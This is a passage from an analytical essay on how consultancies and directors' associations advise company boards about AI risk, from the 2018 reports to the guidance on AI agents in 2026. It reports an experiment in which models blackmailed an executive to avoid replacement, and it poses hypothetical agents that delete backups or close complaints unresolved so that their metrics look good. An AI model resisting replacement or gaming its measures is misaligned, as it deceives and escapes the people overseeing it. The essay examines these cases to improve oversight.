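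This arithmetic can accommodate a catastrophe. A one-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million, which would justify a good deal of prevention. The problem is the source of the numbers. Buehler and colleagues recommend databases of past AI incidents, because whatever created liability before is more likely to do so again. This is good advice for lending bias, but the databases can't include a disaster that has never happened. They also suggest a "red team" exercise in which staff have an incentive to uncover less obvious risks, though only in the company's current uses of AI.

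The accounting firm EY (2019) announced a platform that scores the risk of an AI system. It gives the system a technical score, applies a multiplier for its impact on users, and then reduces the "residual risk" if the company has mature governance and controls. Giving credit for controls makes sense for ordinary software, but the warnings about advanced AI were about systems on which such controls might stop working.

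### Superintelligence in the consultants' reports

The 2018 paper by KPMG's group of auditors names Elon Musk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and mentions the prospect that AI might surpass human brains and threaten humanity. KPMG wrote that it did not set out to dismiss these concerns, but would focus on the practical risks for organisations adopting the technology. The paper therefore belongs under "considered and set aside", although the only reason it gives for setting the concerns aside is that its subject is different.

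Some of those practical risks were closer to Bostrom's than KPMG seems to have noticed. In one example, an AI system turns off encryption to fix an unrelated processing problem, which is a small case of Russell's argument about variables missing from an objective. KPMG did not connect this example to the threat to humanity, which is also in the paper. KPMG also asked whether controls can operate as quickly as AI risks develop, and noted that trading systems carried on unchanged during the financial crisis until people intervened.

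PwC used the most alarming vocabulary. On a web page from about 2019, it sorted AI risks into six groups. The "Control" group has two entries, "Risk of AI going 'rogue'" and "Inability to control malevolent AI", and another group includes "values misalignment". Beside the two control risks, PwC advised that AI, like any other technology, needs organisation-wide oversight with clearly identified risks and controls. PwC's *The responsible AI framework* says companies should be able to detect and correct "rogue" components, or shut them down without taking the whole platform offline, which suggests that "rogue" meant faulty. The word "malevolent" also misrepresents the original argument about losing control of AI, which doesn't depend on malice.

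PwC's 2019 *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has the same gap between its language and its advice. It mentions "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons" only once, at the end of a list of concerns, before presenting a five-part toolkit on governance, ethics and regulation, explainability, security, and bias. It also says that a hijacked AI system could have "potentially catastrophic" results, but its example is a car that misreads a stop sign.

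PwC had some evidence that clients worried about control. In a survey published as its AI predictions for 2019, it asked about 1,000 American executives which threats from AI seemed real over the next five years. Privacy and cyberattacks led in several industries, but the top answer among makers of industrial products, at 39%, was that AI is too complex to understand or control. These executives may well have been thinking of factory machinery.

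Two reports were entirely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can. McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, 2020) began with warnings that AGI would seriously threaten civilisation. It responded that many respected researchers thought AGI was decades away, and cited Rodney Brooks's prediction of 2300. But it also quoted the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who in 2017 put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 25%, and the report concluded that even a small probability of AGI in the next decade justified paying attention.

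Berruti and colleagues applied that conclusion only to business. None of the seven steps they recommended to executives deals with the threat to civilisation. One is to invest in ambitious AI companies as a hedge against "existential risks your business might face", which meant advising readers worried by the opening paragraph to help fund the technology. They also gave a technical reason to doubt that AI would rapidly improve itself, since it would first have to understand and rewrite vast amounts of code. That was a real obstacle in 2020, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI developers.

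Accenture's *The Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) does not mention danger. It presents AGI as a distant prospect, with profitable advances along the way, such as chatbots that can cope when a customer says something unexpected. It calls full AGI "overkill" for most purposes, giving the example of a digital waiter, which only has to know the menu and the customers.

| Firm | Year | Risks named | General AI or loss of control | Outcome |
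|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 2018 | 17 categories, from strategy to business continuity | Threat to humanity, citing Musk and Bostrom | Considered and set aside: not the paper's subject |
| Deloitte | 2018 | Model, technology, compliance, conduct, people, market, supplier | A "kill switch" for returning to the old process | Diluted |
| McKinsey | 2019 | Data, technology, security, models, interaction with people | General intelligence as a "holy grail"; operators who react too late | Diluted |
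| PwC | About 2019 | Performance, security, control, economic, societal, ethical | "Rogue" and "malevolent" AI | Diluted |
| Berruti and colleagues (McKinsey) | 2020 | Threat to civilisation; disruption of business | The whole subject | Considered and set aside: decades away |
| Accenture | 2021 | Occasional wrong answers | The whole subject, as an opportunity | Left out |
| Buehler and colleagues (McKinsey) | 2021 | Privacy, security, fairness, transparency, safety, third parties | Only injury to staff or others | Diluted |

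The last row is borderline, since a reader could fairly say that an injury at a mine has nothing to do with extreme AI risk. The table omits BCG, though it asked companies to look further than most. In 2020 it advised them to think beyond bias to second- and third-order effects on safety, privacy and society at large. By 2022, the failures at the start of BCG's *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* were biased hiring, unfair lending and wrong diagnoses.

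### What the list caught

For a company that bought or built ordinary AI in those years, the list was good, most clearly in lending. A bank can remove race from its data and still discriminate, because a model can combine postcode and income into a proxy for race. McKinsey gave banks four definitions of fairness to choose from. One of them, "equal opportunity", requires the model to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every protected group. If 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the model approves 90 in one and 70 in the other, it doesn't meet the definition. A board's risk committee can ask for those two numbers and understand them.

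The consultants were also right that some companies had AI they did not know about. McKinsey described a bank whose model risk team was certain that nobody there was using machine learning yet, until it discovered that the bank's new innovation unit had been building models for fraud and cybersecurity. Companies were even more likely to overlook AI in software they had bought. Vendors add AI features to programs a company already uses, often with little announcement, so McKinsey warned that leaders who thought they had no AI could be wrong.

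A later survey of 1,240 people by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* supports this. AIwire's *Recent Study Highlights Rising Dangers of AI* (2023) reports that tools from outside suppliers accounted for 55% of AI failures, so a company that reviewed only its own models would have missed most of them. The figure does not show that purchased tools are worse than those built in-house, since 53% of the organisations used only purchased tools.

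The bank template was also harder to apply to purchased software. McKinsey's *Derisking AI by design* (2020) acknowledged that the traditional methods did not transfer easily, because AI inside a vendor's product is harder to inspect than a credit model, and because the people who check models, IT systems and suppliers work separately. The template has lasted, though. Capgemini's *Model Risk Management* (2025) still described SR 11-7 as the key framework for American banks. In Europe, fewer than 30% of banks had included generative AI and AI agents in their model checks, according to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*. A company that wants a language model cannot insist on a simpler model that its staff understand, as a cautious bank could in 2019.

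## Did the warnings of 2023 and the arrival of AI agents change the consultancies' advice?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made it harder for consultants to treat the danger as a matter for philosophers, because some of the signatories ran companies whose products the consultants' clients were buying.

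The sentence conveyed the scale of the danger but not how it might come about or what a company could do about it. Consultancies could have explained both. They could also have told clients, in a paragraph, that a company that only buys AI has little influence over the danger.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* appeared in June 2023, two weeks after the statement, and estimated that systems which produce text, images or code could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The risks it listed were fairness, intellectual property, privacy, security, explainability, reliability, and effects on organisations, society and the environment. It did not list extinction, but McKinsey had probably finished most of the work before the statement came out.

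McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer from March 2024, told readers that many researchers thought AGI was decades, if not centuries, away. Berruti and colleagues had said much the same in 2020, before the heads of three leading AI developers warned in 2023 of the risk of extinction from AI. The explainer's advice on ethics and security was to deal with cybersecurity, data privacy and algorithmic bias.

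### What the Big Four wrote about

Two texts from one firm are limited evidence. *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four* (Bruno and Skoglund, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, provides broader evidence on that year by examining how Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC wrote about AI. These four firms audit nearly every company in the S&P 500 and earn most of their revenue from other services, so many directors deal with them both as auditors and as sellers of advice.

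The two students chose their documents in four steps:

1. They searched the firms' global websites for "Artificial Intelligence" and kept English documents from 2021 to April 2024 that had real content. This left 66: 25 from EY, 17 from Deloitte, 13 from PwC and 11 from KPMG.
2. They wrote keyword lists for five subjects: benefits, risks and challenges, employees, ethics, and regulation. ChatGPT helped them to extend the lists.
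3. A computer script worked out what share of each document's words came from each list. A document of 2,000 words with 100 risk words would score 5% for risk.
4. They took the five highest-scoring documents for each subject, 25 in all.

The keywords biased the selection of papers. The risk list included "danger", "peril" and "threat", but also "data", "firewall", "malware" and "phishing". It did not include "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophe", and "control" counted as a regulation word. A paper on protecting customer data could therefore score higher for risk than a paper on losing control of AI.

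Fourteen of the 25 documents are from 2023 and eight are from the first four months of 2024. Some of the 2023 documents came out before the extinction statement, but the others could have mentioned it.

Both students then read the 25 documents and attached short labels, such as "Cybersecurity is a top concern", to passages that interested them. They agreed on a common list of labels, sorted it into 22 provisional themes, and merged or dropped themes until they had 12.

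| Area | Themes | What the firms told their readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Ethical considerations | AI needs transparency, accountability and trust |
| Strategy | Adoption and investments; competitive advantage; transformative role; innovation | AI will change whole industries, and companies should invest |
| Practice | Higher productivity; help with managing risk; security and privacy; the quality of data; governance and compliance | AI saves money and catches fraud, but needs good data, security and clear responsibility |
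| Staff | Employees–AI interaction | AI assists people, who need training and must check its work |
| Law | Regulatory landscape and initiatives | Rules lag behind the technology and differ between countries |

Extinction and loss of control appear nowhere in the findings. The word "misalignment" appears once, in Deloitte's definition of historical bias, where it means a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model is supposed to reflect. "Control" mostly means that staff check AI output for accuracy and fairness. PwC, for example, compared generative AI output to first drafts that someone has to verify.

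The closest references to extreme AI risk are vague. Deloitte's 2022 list of ethical risks included "safety concerns about AI-powered systems" and the use of AI to manipulate people. EY remarked that governments have to regulate against concerns that have not fully materialised. As the students report them, neither remark includes how the harm would happen or how large it could be.

The firms changed their advice in 2023 in response to ChatGPT, but the new advice followed problems clients were already having with chatbots. Bruno and Skoglund found new warnings about invented facts, copyright, deepfakes and AI-written phishing emails, and PwC urged executives to give the risks of generative AI higher priority. In a PwC survey, 64% of respondents expected AI to increase cyberattacks, 52% saw misinformation as a risk of generative AI, and 46% were concerned about legal and reputational damage.

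It is harder to tell whether any of the 25 documents mention extinction. The students dropped a provisional theme called "Other Risks" because they found it too general and short of meaningful content, and a passing mention of extinction would probably have ended up there. Their sample also included an EY document on the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. Developers who follow the code are meant to watch for models that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to build, and for models that copy themselves. The EY document was perhaps the most likely of the 25 to mention extreme AI risk, but the students do not cite it in their analysis.

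The sample is also small. Even if the 25 documents had been drawn at random and none had mentioned extinction, about 11% of the firms' documents could still have mentioned it, since a random draw of 25 would then miss them all about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). This draw was not random, and the students were looking for common themes rather than particular words. But they had read all 66 documents and judged that the ones they left out added nothing new. The thesis is therefore decent evidence that the Big Four did not regularly discuss extinction in that period, but weak evidence that none of them ever mentioned it.

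### A count of words about governance

A thesis from Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, *Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hadaoui, 2026), extends the evidence slightly, to 2025. Hadaoui studied twelve Big Four documents, three from each firm. The thesis is about auditing rather than advice to boards, and nine of the twelve documents are reports on the firms' own audit quality or transparency. "High-risk" systems here are those that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, or that could cause a serious error in a company's accounts.

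Hadaoui used directed content analysis, in which the researcher takes the categories from theory before coding the texts. The 60 codes fell into five groups. Governance and assurance accounted for 60% of the coded passages, the use of technology in auditing for 19%, benefits for 10%, audit risk for 9% and professional scepticism for 2%.

None of the 60 codes covers misalignment, loss of control or extinction. The closest codes cover human oversight, models that change after deployment, and auditors who trust automated results too much. A passage about extinction would have gone under another code or none, so the thesis cannot show that the firms left the subject out.

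The percentages deserve caution. Hadaoui coded about 8,660 passages in 699 pages, or more than twelve a page, so the result is closer to a count of vocabulary than of arguments. More than half of the pages are Deloitte's. Hadaoui also found no passages on the benefits of AI in the documents from EY, KPMG and PwC, which is hard to believe because these firms sell audits done with AI. One PwC document is dated 2023 in the sample and 2021 in the list of sources.

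Still, when the Big Four discuss what might go wrong with AI, they mostly describe the policies, monitoring and assigned responsibilities that a company should have. They say much less about professional scepticism, an auditor's habit of questioning evidence that looks sound. This broadly fits what the Gothenburg students found and what the same firms wrote before ChatGPT. Bostrom warned that good behaviour under test may be poor evidence of safety, but advice that covers only which controls to install does not teach readers when to distrust the results.

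### Which risks can executives choose?

McKinsey's yearly survey on the state of AI is one of the most visible sources on what companies worry about. Respondents choose from McKinsey's list of risks, so the results cannot show concern about a risk that isn't listed, however common that concern is.

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) listed 14 risks: inaccuracy, cybersecurity, regulatory compliance, intellectual property, privacy, unauthorised or unintended action, explainability, reputation, fairness, job displacement, environmental impact, national security, physical safety and political stability. The average respondent's organisation was working on four risks, up from two in 2022. McKinsey used 2022 for comparison because its 2023 and 2024 surveys had asked only about generative AI.

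The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), split cybersecurity into two risks and kept the other 13. The two new risks are AI that helps attackers deceive people and AI that helps them exploit technical flaws. Neither edition listed extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, though a few of the options come close.

| Option | Extreme AI risk it might cover | What the answer would leave open |
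|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised or unintended action | Loss of control | Whether a user, an attacker or the system itself caused the action |
| Cybersecurity | Mass-casualty misuse, for example an attack on a power grid | Whether anyone outside the company would be hurt |
| Physical safety | Any of them | Whether one worker or a million people are in danger |
| National security | Mass-casualty misuse | How AI would cause the harm |

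Practicality alone does not explain why extreme AI risk is missing from McKinsey's list. McKinsey could argue that it asks which risks an organisation is working to mitigate, and that a hotel chain can do nothing about extinction. But a hotel chain can do almost as little about political stability or national security, and McKinsey lists both.

The risks on the list are real. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in 2025, 51% had seen at least one bad consequence, most often from inaccurate results. The companies that profited most from AI reported more such consequences than others, particularly over intellectual property and regulation. Alexander Sukharevsky, a McKinsey senior partner, said this was because ambitious companies use AI in more critical work, and concluded that leaders should "pursue a bold agenda". His reasoning makes sense for harm a company can repair, such as a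 copyright claim it can settle, but not for harm that nobody can undo. The survey left out irreversible harms, so its readers had no reason to notice the difference.

Risk is also a minor topic in the surveys as a whole. Singla and colleagues opened with six key findings and Tinkoff and colleagues with seven, which covered adoption, agents, profit, cost, productivity and jobs, but not risk.

### When the software acts

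Until about 2024, most business AI produced something for a person to use, such as a credit score or a draft. AI agents plan a series of steps and carry them out, for example by changing files, sending messages or placing orders. According to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, agents spread first in software engineering in the technology industry, where 24% of respondents reported by mid-2025 that their companies were using them for this work beyond the trial stage. A year later, 40% of large companies, those with over $1 billion in revenue, had moved beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27%. The share of smaller companies that had done so stayed at 22%.

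Agents make one item on McKinsey's list, "unauthorised or unintended action", much more important. They also make it harder to interpret. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud-computing bill, and the agent deletes the backups. There are at least three possible explanations:

- An employee gave the agent access that it should not have had.
- An attacker hid a false instruction in a document that the agent read.
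- The agent worked out correctly that backups cost money, and nobody had told it that they mattered.

The third explanation applies Russell's argument about variables missing from an objective to a single company. A company can fix the first problem with tighter permissions and the second with better security. Both measures would also limit the damage from the third, but the agent would still have the wrong objective and might pursue it another way. A respondent who says that the company is working on unintended action could mean any of the three problems.

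In 2026 the respondents most likely to be working on it were McKinsey's "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit and describe its value as significant. In most parts of the business, they were also more than three times as likely as others to use agents beyond the trial stage. Companies with more agents apparently pay more attention to what the agents do, although only 92 respondents were high performers.

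Oversight of AI agents has not kept up with their adoption, according to Deloitte (2026). In its survey, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because it compares plans with current practice. Still, Deloitte warned in a headline that agents are "scaling faster than the guardrails", a far less reassuring message than the one it gave financial companies in 2018.

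### Sprawl and digital insiders

McKinsey's longer guidance named the new risks. *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* (June 2025) warned of "uncontrolled autonomy", which sounds like loss of control, and "agent sprawl", which is more mundane. Sprawl happens when different teams build agents and soon nobody knows how many there are or what they can access. The remedy is an inventory with a named owner for each agent, much like the one banks keep for their models.

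*Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* (October 2025) went further and told security managers to think of agents as "digital insiders", because an agent, like an employee, has legitimate access and can do harm from within. McKinsey said this could happen by accident, "through poor alignment", or because someone had compromised the agent. The idea behind misalignment had entered mainstream business advice, as one of several causes of harm.

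Most of McKinsey's examples are about the other causes. In one, a compromised scheduling agent at a healthcare provider asks another agent for patient records, pretending the request comes from a doctor. McKinsey recommends controls that include narrow permissions, checks on each agent's identity, and logs of what agents do and why. It also tells companies to rehearse for an important agent that stops responding or departs from its objective, and to have a fallback and a way to shut the agent down. This is the most useful advice on loss of control in any of the consultancy texts discussed so far. It is still "diluted" by the test used for earlier texts, because the harm stays within one company.

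In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which also described language models as potential insider threats. Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known test, an agent with access to company email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's newest models, did so in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it. The researchers had built the scenario to leave the agent few other options, and at the time they knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

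The experiment offers a way to check the consultants' controls. Identity checks would not have helped, because no attacker was involved and the agent was what it claimed to be. Narrow permissions would have helped, since an agent that cannot read an executive's private email has nothing to threaten him with. Logs would have recorded the threat, but someone would have had to read them in time. The agent made the threat to avoid being replaced, so rehearsing the off switch only to see whether it works is not enough. The company also needs to know what the agent does when it learns that someone is about to use the switch, and most deployers would have to get that information from the developer.

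Calling an agent an insider helps a board because directors already know about rogue traders and employees who steal data, and companies have people whose job is to deal with them. But the comparison understates the scale of the original warning. A dishonest employee is one person, while thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, and if its training has given it a harmful tendency, every copy is likely to have it. One company's insider programme cannot detect or contain a problem spread across so many companies.

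The advice on human oversight has a similar limit. Singla and colleagues found that high performers were more likely to have rules about when a person must validate what a model produces, and McKinsey's Bryce Hall presented the practice as a way to get more value from AI. That may persuade companies that would ignore a safety argument, but the stated purpose of the practice is accuracy. Checking a draft before it goes out is fairly easy, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. The company then has to decide which steps the agent may not take alone, and each one it adds slows the work somewhat.

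In 2026, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because coding agents could help them build it in-house. Tinkoff and colleagues treated this mainly as a change in how companies spend their technology budgets. But a company that builds its own software also can't rely on a supplier to test it, and has to find the faults in the agents' work itself.

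For directors of such companies, the advice of 2025 and 2026 was a clear improvement on the lists of 2019. They could ask for an inventory of agents, an owner for each one and proof that someone had tested the off switch. The advice would be less useful to directors of a frontier AI developer. Permissions and logs at the customer's end do not help them decide whether to release a model that has resisted shutdown in a test, or how much evidence of safety is enough when thousands of other companies will run copies of it.

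## What are company directors taught about AI risk?

In January 2020 the World Economic Forum released an AI toolkit for boards. Two of the three examples in its chapter on risk are the two banks from McKinsey's 2019 article on AI risk. One bank ranked its AI risks and planned for failures, and the other gave up some accuracy for models its staff could understand. Directors' associations later wrote their own guides, and the best known of them also kept to risks familiar to banks.

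### The World Economic Forum's toolkit

Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum told Fortune (2019) that many boards had to make decisions about AI without really understanding it. The Forum was then preparing *Empowering AI Leadership*, a toolkit for boards. It has a glossary and 13 modules, which match the committees and subjects that boards already have. Eight modules cover strategy, including brand, customers and competition. Four cover control (audit, ethics, governance and risk), and one sets out directors' general duties. A member of the audit committee can read the audit module alone, although the Forum strongly recommends that every director read the one on ethics.

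The World Economic Forum wrote its AI toolkit with staff on loan from Accenture, IBM, the Spanish bank BBVA, the oil company Saudi Aramco and the drinks maker Suntory. Their partners were the Australian Institute of Company Directors, a law firm, a software company and an AI consultancy. The Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020) reports that more than 100 companies and technology experts took part over a year. The contributors knew a lot about selling, buying and using AI, but none of the named partners specialised in how advanced AI might escape control.

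In the toolkit's introduction, the Forum tells directors that general AI is "many years away" and describes it as robots that think, respond and act like people. The remark comes in a passage about what the technology will soon be able to do. The toolkit never mentions that general AI might be dangerous, so it doesn't count as "considered and set aside". The description of humanlike robots is also misleading, since Russell's argument requires only a system that is very good at reaching an objective.

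The risk module mentions deaths and warns that faulty models can cause wrong diagnoses, injuries and stock-market crashes. The consequences it then lists are lost business, damaged reputations, lawsuits and fines. It also names risks to society, such as misinformation that undermines democracy. Whoever prepares the board's discussion is supposed to separate hype about AI risk from reality, but the module doesn't explain how. The ethics material also makes a commercial case. According to a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches toolkit to help corporate boards build AI-first companies* (2020), ignoring ethical concerns "could drive away clients, partners, and employees".

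The Forum gets closest to the problem of control in a worksheet. The World Economic Forum's *Governance* module has the board complete it in four steps:

1. List the company's AI activities that need oversight, from choosing suppliers to dealing with a system that fails.
2. Check whether anyone already oversees each of them.
3. Decide whether the company needs an AI ethics board, and which board committee should take on AI.
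4. For each activity, write down who oversees it, who approves it, who decides, who recommends or advises, who carries it out and who only needs to know.

The listed activities include setting an AI system's objective and weighing it against possible unintended effects. They also include deciding whether people should be "in the loop" and take part in each decision, "over the loop" and able to override the system, or out of the loop. At a lender, for example, the ethics board might advise on a credit model's objective, the head of lending might choose it, and the risk committee might oversee that choice.

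This exercise is a good way to introduce directors to Russell's point about variables missing from an objective. But the worksheet implies that a company can have an override simply by deciding to, whereas Bostrom and Russell argued that a capable system might find ways to prevent people from using one. The toolkit is "diluted" because it omits this argument and gives no sense of how large the harm could be.

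A director could have found the missing step through the module's reading list, which includes the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led. Few directors probably followed it up, because the list has more than a dozen other entries and the module is one of 13.

### American guides after ChatGPT

In 2023 the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), which had more than 23,000 members, published a short guide, *AI and Board Governance*, with the Data & Trust Alliance. Chief executives founded the Alliance, and its members include Walmart, Pfizer, IBM and Meta. The guide cites documents from September 2023, so it came out at least three months after the statement on extinction.

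NACD lists six common risks: bias, models that nobody can explain, privacy, security, misuse, and "model drift", where a model's behaviour changes over time until it no longer suits its purpose. None of them involves an AI system that resists correction. Misuse is the closest to extreme AI risk, but NACD's examples are malware, fraudulent emails and fake news. NACD also mentions the promises leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, which included testing for biological dangers, but only as an example of companies adopting standards where there was no national law.

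NACD advises boards to allow only AI systems that have the characteristics of "trustworthy AI", one of which is that people can explain and interpret the system. Yet a few pages earlier, NACD acknowledges that this is not always possible with machine learning. A board that followed the advice literally would have to ban most language models. NACD probably did not intend that, since it also encourages boards to look for ways to profit from AI.

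NACD also warns that poor governance can waste capital on an unsafe model that the company then has to retrain or abandon. Wasted money is the main harm for a retailer with a faulty sales forecast. But if a frontier developer has built an unsafe model, abandoning it would be the good outcome, and the board's hardest job might be to insist on it.

In 2024 an NACD commission produced a report on technology in the boardroom, subtitled "Driving Trust and Value". The report's summary appears in Stanford Law School's *Supplemental Materials*, a reading list that also includes law firms' advice to boards and papers on AI's effects on jobs and the environment. NACD later cited the report to support the view that companies should be open about their use of AI to keep the trust of shareholders and others.

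The next guide, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), was mainly about getting a financial return from AI projects. It was written for NACD with the staff of the Data & Trust Alliance, and divided the board's work into strategy, capital allocation, risk and competence. The risk section is about tools bought from suppliers, and warns that they can behave unpredictably, that buyers often cannot see how they work, that their training data may contain errors or private information, and that it may be unclear who owns their output. It also tells directors to watch for "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without approval.

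These warnings are useful to a company deploying AI. But the guide contains little about software that acts by itself, even though it came out in September 2025, three months after Anthropic published its blackmail experiment. One company in the guide trained its directors with a simulated crisis, a discrimination lawsuit. The exercise would work just as well with an AI agent obstructing the staff trying to switch it off, and would teach directors about a problem few of them have had to consider.

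NACD came closer to discussing loss of control in *AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), a supplement produced with the Internet Security Alliance for directors who oversee cybersecurity. The risks it lists include models whose training data is so complex that it is hard to understand and control what they have learned. The supplement also sets out a seven-step programme for high-risk AI, taken from a lawyer's book about emerging regulation. In the sixth step, a person who notices the system going wrong adjusts it until it is back within safe limits. If that fails, the seventh step is a "kill switch".

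This is better than anything in the 2023 guide because it at least covers the possibility that people might fail to correct a system. But a deployer usually cannot adjust a supplier's language model, so the sixth step is a job for the developer. The seventh step assumes that the switch will work. The supplement ends with more than 50 questions for directors, on subjects from competitors to insurance, but none is about whether anyone has tested the switch.

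The supplement recommends further training from NACD and Carnegie Mellon University, which offer directors a joint certificate in cyber-risk oversight. Cyber-risk training is a natural place to cover AI risk, since security specialists are used to opponents who look for ways around a control. They would only need to consider that the company's own software might do the same.

### Guides from Australia and Europe

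The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) helped write the Forum's toolkit and recommended it to its members in *Does your board have an ethical AI toolkit?* (2020). In June 2024, the AICD and the Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, published a guide on how organisations that use AI should arrange responsibilities, skills, controls and monitoring.

In Britain, the Institute of Directors (IoD) offered boards 12 principles in 2023 and later revised its guidance. The revised edition, *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, describes AI as a political issue as well as a technical one, and refers to a "so-called 'global race' for profit, control and geopolitical influence". The American guides mostly lack this point, which matters because a race is one of the main reasons a developer might release a system before anyone knows it is safe. However, the IoD uses "control"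 to mean something companies and countries compete for, not something people might lose to a machine.

The French business school INSEAD developed its *AI Governance Principles for Boards* with KPMG. The steering committee's members, who together sat on over 25 company boards, tested the principles against problems they had met on those boards. INSEAD presents the principles as suitable for any organisation, whatever its experience with AI.

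The Corporate Governance Institute, a commercial provider of director training, made the clearest use of AI safety researchers' vocabulary. Boyd's (2024) presentation for one of its webinars includes two slides on control, one about AI manipulating people and the other about people manipulating AI. The next slide, headed "The Alignment Problem: Profit and Safety", defines alignment as the issue of how to make AI systems compatible with human moral values. The slides immediately after it cover what boards need to know and ask.

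Boyd defines alignment by its purpose but not by what happens without it, and the slides do not cover how much harm could follow. Boyd may have explained more aloud. Boyd also advises directors not to follow an AI recommendation if the system cannot explain its reasoning. This rule is sound only if the explanation is the real reason, and a language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, including a decision it reached in some other way.

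| Text | Year | Intended reader | Risks named | Loss of control or catastrophe | Committee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2020 | Any company, mainly deployers | Strategic, operational, financial, ethical, legal, reputational; harm to society | General AI "many years away"; human override and fallback plans | The board chooses, and may add an ethics board | Diluted |
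| NACD | 2023 | Deployers, some of which build models | Bias, explainability, privacy, security, misuse, drift | Misuse only, as ordinary crime | Existing committees share the work | Diluted |
| Boyd | 2024 | Directors in general | Manipulation, unexplained decisions, conflict with human values | The alignment problem, in one sentence | None on the slides about control | Diluted |
| NACD and the Internet Security Alliance | 2025 | Deployers, with a note for makers of AI products | Cyberattacks, drift, opacity, hasty adoption | A "kill switch" for a system that people cannot correct | Full board or a committee; a technology or product committee for AI makers | Diluted |
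| Sandlin and colleagues | 2025 | Deployers | Unpredictable results, opacity, tainted data, ownership of output | None | Audit for risk; others for staff and skills | Left out |

The 2023 guide is a borderline case, because malware and fake news are much less severe than mass casualties. More importantly, all five texts are mainly for companies that use AI, so a director of a frontier developer who relied on them would learn how to oversee the developer's customers rather than the developer itself. The cybersecurity supplement includes advice for AI makers, but it amounts to a suggestion about committees.

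### Would the questions expose a misaligned system?

Directors cannot test a model themselves, so most of these guides give them questions to put to managers. The managers' answers might not reveal that a system is misaligned. For example, a hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints and measures its success by how few are still open at the end of the month. If the agent learned to close complaints without solving them, it would be misaligned, but its figures would look excellent.

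| What the board asks for | Source | A truthful answer | Does it expose the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are all AI activities overseen under the current governance structure?" | World Economic Forum | Yes, by the audit committee. | No |
| "Through which compliance framework is the company testing its models?" | NACD | The one from NIST. | No, because it names a method and no result |
| The number of AI tools from outside suppliers | Sandlin and colleagues | Forty-one. | No |
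| Whether the company has allowed for drift | NACD and the Internet Security Alliance | Yes, and open complaints have stayed low since the launch. | No, because the agent produces that figure |
| Whether the evidence comes from the AI's own logs or a person is involved | NACD and the Internet Security Alliance | It comes from the agent's logs. | Not by itself, but it tells the board where to look |

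The question about drift fails because a company that watches only for change will not notice a fault that was there from the start. According to the supplement, a system has drifted when it no longer fits the assumptions of its original design, perhaps because customers have changed. The complaints agent may have behaved the same way since its first day.

The question about logs is the best of them. If everything the company knows about the agent comes from the agent, a director can ask someone to telephone 50 customers whose complaints the agent closed. Sandlin and colleagues call the underlying problem "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their oversight. They were thinking of managers who decide what the board sees, but the idea applies equally well to software that supplies the evidence used to assess it.

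Another promising question in the supplement is whether the company has used "red teams", people who deliberately try to make a system fail. The board would learn very little from a "yes". A useful answer would describe a test in which the agent could have improved its score by cheating, and report how often it cheated and whether it behaved differently when it had reason to think someone was checking. Few companies using a supplier's model could run that test in any depth, but they could ask the supplier for its results, and it would be useful to learn if the supplier had never run such a test.

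Even good questions like these work best when people can still inspect and stop the system. Phoning customers catches the complaints agent because the agent has no influence over what they say. Bostrom worried about a system capable enough to anticipate the check.

### Bringing catastrophe into the boardroom

By 2026, boards could book at least one speaker to talk to them about AI catastrophe. Neil Thompson leads MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing and AI, and was the senior author of a large survey of experts. In August 2026, Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' agency, used the survey to promote him for board sessions and private advice.

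*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 types of AI risk, they divided their probabilities among five levels of harm for the period up to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy.

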